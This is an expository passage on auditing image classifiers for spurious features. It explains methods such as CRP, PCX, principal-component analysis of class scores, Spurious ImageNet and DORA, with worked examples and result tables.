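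CRP can also expose a common shortcut from a single picture. For a man in swimming trunks standing in water, the five most relevant neurons in one layer represented the upper body, skin, hair and water, and none clearly represented the trunks. Switching off the neurons for bare skin quickly lowered the network's confidence. Anders and colleagues had found the same reliance on bare upper bodies by clustering explanations for the whole class.

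In another case, a network that classified faces as male or female treated a woman's yellow collar as evidence against "female". A reader with only the heat map might have attributed this to the colour, but the reference images for the neurons involved showed shirt collars, which suggests that the network was responding to the shape.

The researchers also examined a skin-lesion classifier, which relied on neurons that respond to coloured plasters. They copied the activations produced by a plaster into the network's processing of 160 pictures without one, and the average score for harmless moles rose. When they replaced the plaster's activations with those of plain skin in 25 other pictures, the average score fell. This is strong evidence that the model used the plasters, although earlier work had already identified them as a problem in this dataset.

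### A user study with a known shortcut

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* also tested whether non-experts could use these explanations. The researchers trained two networks on ImageNet pictures. For the first, they added a black border only to pictures from 30 classes, so the border became a useful clue. For the second, they added it to every picture, so it carried no information. On the pictures in the study, cropping out the border lowered the first network's score by an average of 31.2% and the second's by 0.3%.

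The study recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 to each of five kinds of explanation. Each participant saw explanations for 14 pictures, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. One of the methods, SHAP, estimates how much each region matters by hiding regions in many combinations.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants' confidence | Perceived clarity |
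|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants did much better with CRP than with the other methods, although they found it the least clear. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did little better than guessing. CRP also caused fewer false alarms. When the border had no effect, participants wrongly blamed it 27.4% of the time with CRP and 47.4% with Grad-CAM.

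Two features of the study limit what it means for audits. Participants knew that the border was the possible problem, so they did not have to discover it. The CRP explanations also included a short text label for each concept, suggested by a program and sometimes edited by the researchers. Some of CRP's advantage may have come from these labels, and an auditor of a new model would have to write or check them.

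### Many maps for one prediction

CRP takes little computing time. On one graphics card, ranking 50,000 pictures for every neuron in VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers took 21 minutes, and preparing the cropped reference images took another 28 minutes. After that, explaining a prediction through its most relevant concepts took less than a second. Computing maps for all 512 neurons of a late layer took 8 seconds.

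Reading the explanations takes much longer. In this late layer, an average of 100 neurons accounted for 95% of the relevance in favour of a prediction, though switching off only the 20 most relevant reduced the network's confidence by 95%. Even 20 neurons mean 20 heat maps, each with its own reference images. If an auditor spent a minute on each neuron, reading 267 predictions from the running example would take 89 hours, compared with about four and a half hours for ordinary heat maps. The real figure would be lower because many neurons recur from one picture to the next, but the auditor would also have to choose which layers to examine.

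The roles of some neurons remain unclear even after careful study. In a picture of a koala, several highly relevant neurons were linked to the face, but the researchers could not determine what each contributed.

An auditor who understands every concept in a prediction may still not know whether the combination is normal for the class. If water contributes to a prediction of "flamingo", the model may be using water for most flamingos or only for that picture. To find out, the auditor has to compare the prediction with other "flamingo" predictions.

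### Typical combinations of concepts

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced PCX to make this comparison. For each training picture in a class, PCX computes the relevance of every neuron in a layer, usually with LRP, and sums it over the neuron's grid. It then scales the sums so that their absolute values add up to 1. The resulting list *ν* has one number per neuron and describes the mix of concepts behind the prediction.

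SpRAy can work with similar lists from inner layers. PCX differs in fitting a Gaussian mixture model to them, which describes the class as several overlapping clouds of points:

*p*(*ν*) = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ *N*(*ν*; *μ*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ).

Here *λ*ᵢ is the weight of cloud *i*, and the weights add up to 1. The mean *μ*ᵢ is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix *C*ᵢ describes its width and how the relevances of different neurons vary together. For *m* neurons, the density of one cloud is

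*N*(*ν*; *μ*, *C*) = exp(−½ (*ν* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*ν* − *μ*)) / √((2π)ᵐ det *C*).

Each mean is a prototype, a typical way the model recognises the class. To make it easier to interpret, the software shows the training pictures closest to it and its most relevant concepts. For a new prediction, log *p*(*ν*) measures how ordinary the mix of concepts is, and *ν* − *μ* for the nearest prototype shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. In the researchers' flamingo example, water was more relevant than in the prototype and the colour red was less relevant.

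Suppose the model has found two prototypes for "carton", and consider only the cardboard and lettering neurons. The first prototype represents plain cartons and has a weight of 0.7 and a mean of (0.30, 0.05), so cardboard has 30% of the relevance and lettering 5%. The second represents cartons with a watermark and has a weight of 0.3 and a mean of (0.15, 0.25). In both clouds, each neuron's relevance has a standard deviation of 0.05 and varies independently of the other's. Three new predictions would get these scores:

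| Picture | Cardboard | Lettering | log *p*(*ν*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain carton | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| Carton with watermark | 0.15 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Cat in a carton | 0.05 | 0.00 | −9.1 |

The watermarked carton is one standard deviation from the second mean, where that cloud has a density of 38.6. Multiplying by the cloud's weight of 0.3 gives 11.6. The first cloud adds almost nothing to this, and the natural logarithm of 11.6 is about 2.5. The cat picture is an outlier, far from both means, because most of its relevance is on other neurons.

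The watermarked carton gets an ordinary score even though the model relied heavily on the watermark, because the score measures how typical a prediction is. An auditor who looked only at outliers would miss this shortcut.

### Watermarks, cats and fences

This is why Dreyer and colleagues recommend studying the prototypes as well as the outliers. When they fitted a single prototype to ImageNet's carton class, the prototype's most characteristic concept was the Chinese watermark. Anders and colleagues had already found this shortcut with SpRAy, and PCX confirmed it by describing the typical prediction. A feature that appears in nearly every picture of a class may not form a separate group in SpRAy, but its neurons have high relevance in the mean, where an auditor can see them but still has to recognise the concept as spurious.

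The pictures of cats in cartons first appeared as a group of unusual predictions. The network gave these pictures a high probability of being cartons, and neurons for cat features contributed to that score. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, the cat pictures got their own prototype.

One of the eight prototypes for the white wolf class had high relevance on neurons for fences. A fence could also make a prediction an outlier. The model relied strongly on the fence in a picture of an ostrich behind one, and that prediction had an unusually low likelihood for its class. Whether a shortcut appears as a prototype or an outlier therefore depends partly on how common it is.

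Other prototypes revealed problems with the data. One for "tiger cat" consisted of tigers, and several classes had a prototype for blurred pictures. Blur is hard to see in an ordinary heat map, but PCX showed it as a separate concept in classes such as "milk can" and "Windsor tie".

The Windsor tie class also shows that typical predictions can be wrong. The network classified a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a Windsor tie, and the picture counted as typical because it resembled a prototype with high relevance on blur. An automatic check based on the likelihood would accept such errors until someone noticed the problem in the prototype.

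### How well the prototypes describe the model

Dreyer and colleagues evaluated PCX with several measures, using 20 ImageNet classes for some of them and groups of related animals for others:

- **Faithfulness** measures how much the class score falls when they switch off neurons in the order of their relevance in the nearest prototype.
- **Stability** measures how similar the prototypes are when they fit them to different subsets of the data. A score of 100 means identical directions.
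- **Coverage** is the percentage of new pictures that PCX assigns to the right one of eight related classes, each with one prototype. Guessing would score 12.5.
- **Outlier detection** is the AUROC, here multiplied by 100, for separating pictures of those eight classes from pictures of other animals in the same family. Guessing would score 50.

They compared prototypes made from relevances with prototypes made from average activations. Higher scores are better for every measure, and these are averages over several layers:

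| Measure | Input | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Relevance | 12.2 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Faithfulness | Activation | 11.1 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Stability | Relevance | 91.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Stability | Activation | 98.7 | 98.8 | 92.8 |
| Coverage | Relevance | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Coverage | Activation | 24.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | Relevance | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
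| Outlier detection | Activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |

Relevance was only slightly more faithful but much better at distinguishing the classes. Activation was more stable in two of the three networks, but this is of limited use if its prototypes hardly distinguish one species from another.

These tests measure only indirectly how well PCX finds shortcuts, because the outliers were other species and the known strategies were whole classes. A watermark or fence may change the mix of concepts less than a different animal does. The scores also do not measure what share of a model's shortcuts would appear among the prototypes or outliers.

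### The number of prototypes

The auditor has to choose the number of prototypes in advance, and a small number can hide a shortcut. If the two carton clouds in the example above shared one prototype, its mean would be (0.255, 0.11), which describes neither group well. Lettering would still be noticeable because 30% of the pictures have a watermark. If only 1% had one, as in the running example, the watermarked pictures would raise the average relevance of lettering only from 0.05 to 0.052.

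Real classes show the same effect. With one prototype, ImageNet's fireboat class seemed to consist of boats spraying water, and boats that weren't spraying appeared only with more prototypes. Adding prototypes generally improved coverage and outlier detection but made the prototypes less stable, and it did not significantly change their faithfulness.

Using many prototypes might not reveal the 13 watermarked pictures in the running example. With eight prototypes, each covers an average of 162 of the 1,300 pictures, and the algorithm may use them all for more common differences such as viewpoint or background. Estimating a separate cloud from 13 pictures would also be hard, because a full covariance matrix for 512 neurons contains 131,328 different numbers. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few pictures.

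K-means is a simpler alternative that finds group centres without estimating covariances. It did almost as well as the mixture model in some tests. For VGG-16, coverage was 55.7% with k-means and 56.4% with the mixture model. The difference was larger for EfficientNet-B0, with 66.9% for k-means and 71.3% for the mixture model.

The 13 pictures would be more likely to appear among the outliers. If the watermark changed the mix of concepts enough to put all 13 among the 5% of pictures with the lowest likelihood, an auditor would find them by looking at only 65 pictures. If the model relied on the watermark only slightly, or if the class contained many other unusual pictures, the 13 could be much further down the list.

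Reading eight prototypes for each of 1,000 classes would take about 133 hours at one minute each, compared with the 4,450 hours calculated earlier for random heat maps. One minute is optimistic, though, because the auditor has to compare several example pictures and name the main concepts. Checking the outliers takes more time. A different layer may also produce different prototypes.

### Floods and cars in drone pictures

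*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX beyond classification. The researchers used drone pictures from a flood to study a segmentation network, which marks the flooded area pixel by pixel, and a detection network, which draws boxes around cars. Each list of concept relevances describes one predicted flood area or box rather than a whole picture. In some layers of the segmentation network, one branch controls how much of another branch's signal passes through. LRP had no suitable rule for these layers, so the researchers assigned all the relevance to the branch carrying the signal.

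The relevances were tested by removing neurons in order of importance, or adding them back, and measuring how the network's output changed on 100 pictures. LRP, gradients and Grad-CAM all ranked the neurons well. Ranking them by activation was only slightly better than a random order, which supports the use of relevance in PCX. The test covered the last four convolutional layers of the flood network and every eighth layer of the car detector.

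With four prototypes, the car detector's predictions fell into groups of white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training examples, and its mix of concepts was almost the opposite of the average for cars. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection belongs to this group.

They also show a case in which the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because a neuron they call "white vehicle side windows" had unusually high relevance. But this neuron is in the network's first convolutional layer, where each neuron takes input from only a few pixels. It probably responds to a simple pattern of brightness or colour that car windows and roof windows share, and the reference images may make it seem more specific than it is.

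The roof window is one example from a detector that makes many mistakes. The detector's F1 score for cars, which accounts for both missed cars and false detections, was 0.571, where 1 is perfect. To find out whether the outlier score is useful in practice, researchers would have to measure how many of the false detections and how many of the correct ones it flags.

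## Inspecting neurons and principal directions class by class

PCX summarises the predictions for a class, and the auditor then works out which concepts they contain. Two large audits of ImageNet instead started with the concepts. For each class, the researchers selected a few internal features of a network and asked people whether each one belonged to the object. The amount of human review therefore depends on the number of classes, not the number of images.

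Both audits used the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. The score of class *k* is a weighted sum of the activations in this layer:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *a*ⱼ(*x*) + *b*ₖ,

where *a*ⱼ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *j*, *w*ₖⱼ is the weight between neuron *j* and class *k*, and *b*ₖ is a constant. The product *w*ₖⱼ*a*ⱼ(*x*) is exactly what neuron *j* adds to the score, so there is no need for LRP.

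### Five neurons per class

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) carried out the first of these audits on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer. For each class, they averaged every neuron's contribution over the training images that the network assigned to the class, and kept the five with the highest averages.

The network was adversarially robust: it had been trained on pictures altered slightly to mislead it, and had learned to resist such changes. Altering a picture to activate one of this network's neurons more strongly usually produces something recognisable, whereas with an ordinary network the result looks like noise.

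For each neuron, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five pictures that activated it most among those assigned to the class, each with a heat map and a version altered to activate the neuron further. The altered versions help when a heat map covers two things. In one example, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the neuron responded to the wires. But the workers seem to have relied mainly on the heat maps. When explaining their answers, they used "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times.

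For each neuron, five workers saw a description of the class and decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background. If at least three chose separate object or background, the feature counted as spurious for that class. An earlier version of the task defined a spurious feature as anything you could remove without changing the label, but under that definition workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious.

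Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes and found 160 spurious features in 93 of them. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) added the other 768 classes. Across all 1,000 classes, with five neurons each, 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs were spurious. At least one neuron was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15.

The label has to apply to a neuron-class pair because the same neuron can be legitimate for one class and spurious for another. One neuron responds to mountains, which are essential to "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, report that 63.8% of the spurious features are legitimate for some other class.

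The workers received $0.10 per answer and earned about $8 an hour on average, which implies about 45 seconds per answer. At 25 answers per class, that is nearly 19 minutes per class and about 310 hours for all of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues say that one person with a suitable interface needs only 30 to 40 seconds per class, or 8 to 11 hours in total. Most of the difference comes from asking five people and having them write down their reasons. The workers sometimes disagreed. For the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, three thought a neuron responded to the mountains and two thought it responded to the animal, so a single reader could have given either answer.

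A spurious label also doesn't show that an ordinary network relies on the feature. To test this, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions of the 65 pictures per class that activated the neuron most, and measured how far the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell. For "drake", noise on any spurious feature, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. For "bullet train", noise on one spurious feature lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, or one picture out of 65.

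### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked at directions instead of single neurons. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. For class *k*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each activation by its weight for the class. This gives a list *ψ*(*x*) with the entries *w*ₖⱼ*a*ⱼ(*x*).
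2. Average these lists over the class's training pictures to get the mean, *m*, and subtract it from each list.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the results and its eigenvectors *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, each of length 1. These are the principal directions.
4. Compute what each component adds to the score of a picture:

*α*ₗ(*x*) = *s*ₗ · [*v*ₗ · (*ψ*(*x*) − *m*)],

where *s*ₗ is the sum of the entries of *v*ₗ. The part in square brackets measures how far the picture lies from the mean in direction *l*, and *s*ₗ converts this distance into points of the class score. The score is then

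*f*ₖ(*x*) = *c* + Σₗ *α*ₗ(*x*),

where *c* is the average score of the class's training pictures.

Suppose three neurons determine the score for "hummingbird". One responds to the bird, one to the colour red and one to plastic. The class has ten training pictures. The bird neuron adds 6 to the score in the five pictures with a clear view of the bird, and 4 in the five with a poor view. The red and plastic neurons each add 3 in the two pictures that include a red plastic bird feeder, one from each group, and 1 in the other eight. The constant *b*ₖ is 0. On average, the neurons add 5, 1.4 and 1.4, so *c* is 7.8.

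The red and plastic neurons always rise together, so the analysis combines them into one direction, (0, 1, 1)/√2. This is the first component because the pictures vary most along it. The second is the bird neuron alone, (1, 0, 0). For a picture with a feeder, the red and plastic neurons are each 1.6 above their average, so the picture's distance along the first direction is 3.2/√2. The first component adds this distance times *s*₁, which is √2, so it raises the score by 3.2.

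| Picture | Average score | Feeder component | Bird component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of bird, no feeder | 7.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 8 |
| Poor view of bird, no feeder | 7.8 | −0.8 | −1 | 6 |
| Clear view of bird at feeder | 7.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 12 |
| Feeder, no bird | 7.8 | 3.2 | −5 | 6 |

A feeder without a bird gets the same score as a poor view of a hummingbird. An auditor who inspected only the five neurons with the highest average contribution might miss this problem. If five neurons for parts of the bird each added 2 on average, they would take all five places, and the red and plastic neurons would rank sixth and seventh.

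### From 2,048 components to ten

Neuhaus and colleagues also used a robust ResNet-50, so each class had 2,048 components. They kept the 128 with the most variation. For each one, they made a synthetic image by starting with plain grey and changing the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make *α*ₗ as large as possible. They then measured how confidently the network assigned each image to the class, and kept the ten components whose images had the highest confidence.

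For each component, a person saw the synthetic image, the five training pictures with the highest *α*ₗ, and Grad-CAM maps of all six. They marked the component as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. The person, a machine-learning researcher, marked 337 components. A second person checked them, and the team removed those on which the two disagreed, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The second person checked only the marked components, so this step could remove false alarms but not recover anything the first person had missed. The first person spent an average of 4.5 seconds on each component's six images and six heat maps, which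 is enough time to recognise a bird feeder but perhaps not a faint watermark.

Rare features also have a disadvantage because they add little variance. A feature that occurs in a share *p* of the pictures and shifts *ψ*(*x*) by a distance *d* adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. This is 0.16*d*² for a feature in 20% of the pictures, and about a sixteenth of that for the watermark in the running example, which is in 1%. The watermark could still be among the top 128 components if the network responded to it strongly, and how often it occurs does not directly affect the confidence for the synthetic image. But when several directions have similarly small variance, principal component analysis may mix them, and the component might then show the watermark together with something else.

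The watermark also overlaps the object, so the Grad-CAM maps would probably highlight both, and the component would fail the third condition. Workers in the Salient ImageNet study might have chosen "main object" for the same reason.

### Features that trigger a class by themselves

People also use context to recognise things, so Neuhaus and colleagues do not count every use of a spurious feature as harmful. They call a feature harmful if it is enough to make the network predict the class when the object is absent. The watermark in the running example could be harmful in this sense.

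They distinguish two ways this can happen. In a class extension, the network applies the label to things outside the class, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars or eucalyptus leaves without koalas. In the second, two classes share a feature. Jets of water occur with both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so the network labels many fountains "fireboat".

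To test the features on real photographs, the researchers searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures. They ranked the pictures by *α*ₗ for a spurious component and checked the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the class object but that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. For the classes they tried, this left between 77 pictures ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car"). OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so many of the pictures kept for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead, and the researchers searched Flickr for more pictures of feeders. All four networks labelled some pictures of feeders "hummingbird", including pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

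These pictures show that the error occurs, but not how often, because the team selected pictures that fooled the networks. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a smaller test on pictures chosen without using any network. They collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, of buildings or canals without gondolas, and of US flags without flagpoles. The robust network classified six of the feeder pictures as "hummingbird", eight of the building or canal pictures as "gondola" and seven of the flag pictures as "flagpole".

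They then applied SpuFix, a repair that subtracts the positive contributions of the components marked as spurious. The errors fell to three, four and zero. The marked components therefore account for much of the network's reliance on these features, but the remaining errors suggest that unmarked components account for some of it.

Other methods could also find bird feeders easily. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%, so someone looking through random heat maps would soon come across one. The example shows that an audit can overlook a common and obvious feature, but it doesn't test how well principal components reveal rare ones.

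### The Spurious ImageNet benchmark

Neuhaus and colleagues used 100 of their features, each from a different class, to build a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures per feature. Two people agreed that each picture showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of the same four networks had assigned the picture to that class.

A model's score for a class is an AUC, which has the same meaning as the AUROC used earlier. Here it is the probability that the model gives a higher probability for the class to an ImageNet test picture of the object than to a picture of the spurious feature alone. A model that ignored the feature should score 1. The benchmark score is the average over the 100 classes:

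| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and some of these, such as bird feeders and flags, are spurious features here. A network that has learned "flag" as a separate class should be less likely to confuse it with "flagpole". But the benefit was uneven, and some networks trained on ImageNet-21k still had an AUC of only about 0.5 for classes such as "flagpole".

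The way the pictures were selected probably affects the ranking. Every picture in the benchmark fooled at least two of four networks: the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. The benchmark is therefore likely to be harder for these networks and similar ones than for other models, which may partly explain why the standard ResNet-50 scored higher than the more accurate ConvNeXt-L.

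A model can also make many errors despite a high AUC. If a model gave every picture of a quill a probability of 0.9 for "quill" and every picture of handwriting 0.8, the AUC would be 1, but the model would label all the handwriting "quill". One ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for this class and still labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill". For "puck", the same model had an AUC of 0.69 and labelled every picture in the benchmark "puck". Pucks are so small in the training pictures that the network seems to have learned to recognise ice hockey players and the edge of the rink instead.

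The benchmark does not contain the worst possible cases. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) compared its photographs with synthetic pictures of the same kind of feature. The four classifiers tested predicted the associated class more often on the synthetic pictures for every class except "flagpole". *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) also used generated pictures, each showing a clearly visible ImageNet object next to something that is not an ImageNet class. The added object could make a network predict a third class that was not in the picture, and even ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, was strongly affected.

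*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for the known spurious features of seven of the benchmark's classes by tracing how features in a vision transformer's layers combine into a prediction. The three strongest features consistently included the spurious one. Switching off a single feature identified from one picture worked almost as well as SpuFix, which uses all of a class's training pictures.

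*SpurLens* (2025) tested language models that can process pictures on the 100 classes. GPT-4 suggested 32 possible spurious features for each class, and the researchers compared how accurately a model recognised the object with and without each feature. For alligators, the largest gap was 17.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini (water) and 24.7 points for Llama 3.2 (lily pads). Each is the largest of 32 differences, so chance probably inflates it. These gaps also measure failures to recognise an object when the feature is missing, whereas Spurious ImageNet measures false recognition when only the feature is present.

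### Why components found features that neurons missed

The Salient ImageNet audits had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". This count isn't a fair measure of how much better components are than neurons, because Neuhaus and colleagues built the benchmark from spurious features they had found themselves. They also used a different robust network from Salient ImageNet's and inspected ten components per class rather than five neurons.

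To remove some of these differences, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components for the network that Singla and Feizi had used and compared them with its top five neurons. The neurons were often near-duplicates. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top pictures. In the worst class for neurons, there were 28 pairs of identical pictures among the top pictures of different neurons, compared with 10 in the worst class for components, "lumbermill". The components are perpendicular to each other, which makes duplicates less likely. They can also combine neurons that each respond to several concepts.

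Duplicates were a problem for the class "groom", where four of the five neurons responded to very similar pictures but the workers labelled three of them spurious and one legitimate. The components for the same class separated brides, ceilings with lamps, and trees. For "king snake", all the neurons responded to much the same part of the pictures, while one component showed the hands holding the snake. This is good evidence that components show an auditor a wider variety of features than neurons do, but it does not establish what share of the network's shortcuts either method found.

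Comparing the totals of 630 and 322 doesn't settle this either, because the two studies counted differently. Salient ImageNet counted anything that most workers placed outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues also required the synthetic image to show the feature and two people to agree. The 630 are also pairs of class and neuron, so the three spurious "groom" neurons count three times even though they respond to nearly the same thing.

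Components do not capture a feature that is equally strong in every picture of a class, because such a feature adds nothing to the variance. It raises the average score *c*, which no component represents. A ranking by average contribution would place the feature's neuron near the top. In practice, even a very common feature usually varies in size or visibility, which may be why the analysis found the hockey players in the "puck" class.

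### Features outside the top of the list

Five neurons are 0.24% of the penultimate layer, and ten components are about 0.5% of all components. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the neurons ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so there were probably others further down. The time needed for inspection would grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons inspected.

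Both audits also examine only the penultimate layer. Any shortcut that changes the score must affect this layer, but the network may already have combined it with evidence for the object in a polysemantic neuron, and the images that activate that neuron most might not reveal the shortcut.

Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals without a clear location, such as gender or race. Wang and colleagues partly solved this by also showing the images that activate a neuron least. In a network that classified hair colour in CelebA, the faces that activated one neuron most differed in race from those that activated it least, although the heat maps highlighted only the face.

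### Auditing one network through another

Few networks in use are adversarially robust, partly because robustness lowers accuracy, as the table above shows. The auditor therefore usually inspects a substitute for the network in use. An ordinary network also has principal components and reference images, which Neuhaus and colleagues say are in principle enough to identify spurious features. But without useful synthetic images, it is harder to judge whether a feature alone could trigger the class.

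Adversarial training takes a lot of computing power and data, but an auditor may be able to avoid it. Wang and colleagues kept a robust ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a new final layer for each task, which took minutes. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, this revealed that suits and ties counted towards "male" and the colour pink towards "female". The approach may work less well for X-rays, since a network trained on everyday photographs might have no neuron that responds to a chest drain.

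The substitute may also rely on different features from the network under audit. Singla and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets depended somewhat more on an object's surroundings than ordinary ResNets did, so an ordinary network might not use some of the features found this way. The method could also miss features, because a robust network may ignore fine patterns that an ordinary one uses.

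Wang and colleagues compared 89 models to test how far findings from one transfer to another. For each class with a spurious feature, they subtracted a model's accuracy on the ten validation pictures where the feature was weakest from its accuracy on the ten where it was strongest. The correlation of these differences across classes averaged 0.69 between pairs of models. One model's results explain about half of the variation in another's, and the true agreement may be higher because each accuracy comes from only ten pictures. The correlation was lowest for CLIP models trained on captioned pictures without further training on ImageNet.

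Networks that agree on average can still differ widely on a single feature. When Singla and colleagues added noise to one spurious feature of the three-toed sloth, accuracy fell by 64.6 percentage points for a standard ResNet-50 but only 4.6 for a vision transformer. Vision transformers often tolerate noise better, which may explain part of the gap. An auditor would still have to test the feature on the network being audited, preferably with real pictures that contain the feature but no sloth.

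## Searching a whole layer for unexpected concepts

The two ImageNet audits inspected only the five or ten features per class that looked most important, so they could miss shortcuts further down the list. An auditor can also compare all the neurons in a layer and look for outliers. A neuron for watermarks, for example, should behave differently from hundreds of neurons for fur, wheels and leaves.

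### Mapping neurons by their relevance

Pahde and colleagues describe a way to do this with relevances:

1. Choose a layer and a set of pictures, preferably from one class. With several classes, the neurons may simply group by class.
2. Compute the relevance of every neuron for every prediction, and reduce each neuron's grid to one number. The result is a table with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron.
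3. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of columns, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Use UMAP or t-SNE to draw the neurons as points on a flat map.
5. Look at the reference images of neurons that lie apart from the rest. An outlier-detection algorithm can suggest which ones to look at first.

SpRAy compares the rows of such a table to find unusual pictures, whereas this method compares the columns to find unusual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons for cardboard and two for lettering:

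| Picture | Cardboard 1 | Cardboard 2 | Lettering 1 | Lettering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain carton | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain carton | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carton with watermark | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain carton | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two cardboard neurons are less than 0.01 apart, and the distance between the two lettering neurons is 0. The first cardboard neuron is 0.64 away from each lettering neuron, so the lettering neurons would form a separate pair on the map.

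A watermark's rarity can even help its neuron stand out. If an object neuron is equally relevant in every picture and a watermark neuron is relevant only in a share *p* of them, the cosine between their columns is √*p*. In the running example, *p* is 1%, so the cosine is 0.1 and the distance is 0.9. This holds only if the watermark neuron has no relevance in the other pictures. If it had a tenth of its usual relevance there, the distance would fall to 0.23, and the neuron might not stand out.

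A shortcut that appears in nearly every picture has the opposite problem, because its neurons are relevant in the same pictures as the neurons for the object. Pahde and colleagues found that dominant shortcuts did not always stand out clearly as outliers. Their examples are a timestamp they added to pictures of the digestive tract and static noise they added to heart recordings. Artificially increased brightness in chest X-rays was also hard to see on the map of neurons, although it was easy to see with SpRAy and PCX.

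The method also relies on redundancy. If every neuron in a layer did something different, all the points would be far apart and none would look unusual.

The map takes little computation. A layer with 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs of neurons, however many pictures the auditor uses. Most of the human time goes into checking the outliers. If each of 1,000 classes had ten outlying neurons and each neuron took a minute to check, the auditor would need about 167 hours.

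### Comparing neurons by their preferred pictures

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) compares neurons by how they respond to each other's preferred pictures. To find a neuron's preferred pictures, it splits a dataset into blocks and takes the picture from each block that activates the neuron most. Using several blocks makes the result depend less on a single odd picture. For instance, the picture in the whole ImageNet validation set that most activated a ResNet-18's "Siberian husky" output belonged to the "dogsled" class.

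Let *m*(*i*, *j*) be the average activation of neuron *j* on the preferred pictures of neuron *i*. Each neuron's preferred pictures then give one vector:

*r* = (*m*(*i*, *i*), *m*(*i*, *j*)) and *r*′ = (*m*(*j*, *i*), *m*(*j*, *j*)).

The distance between the neurons is

√((1 − cos *θ*) / 2),

where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. If each neuron has an activation of 10 on its own pictures and 0 on the other's, the vectors are at right angles and the distance is 0.71. If each has an activation of 6 on the other's pictures, the distance falls to 0.24. In another version, the vectors contain the responses of all the neurons in the layer instead of only two.

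An unexpectedly small distance can be as informative as a large one. In the same ResNet-18, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" were close to each other although the objects look nothing alike. Some of the preferred pictures activated both outputs, and these pictures shared a watermark.

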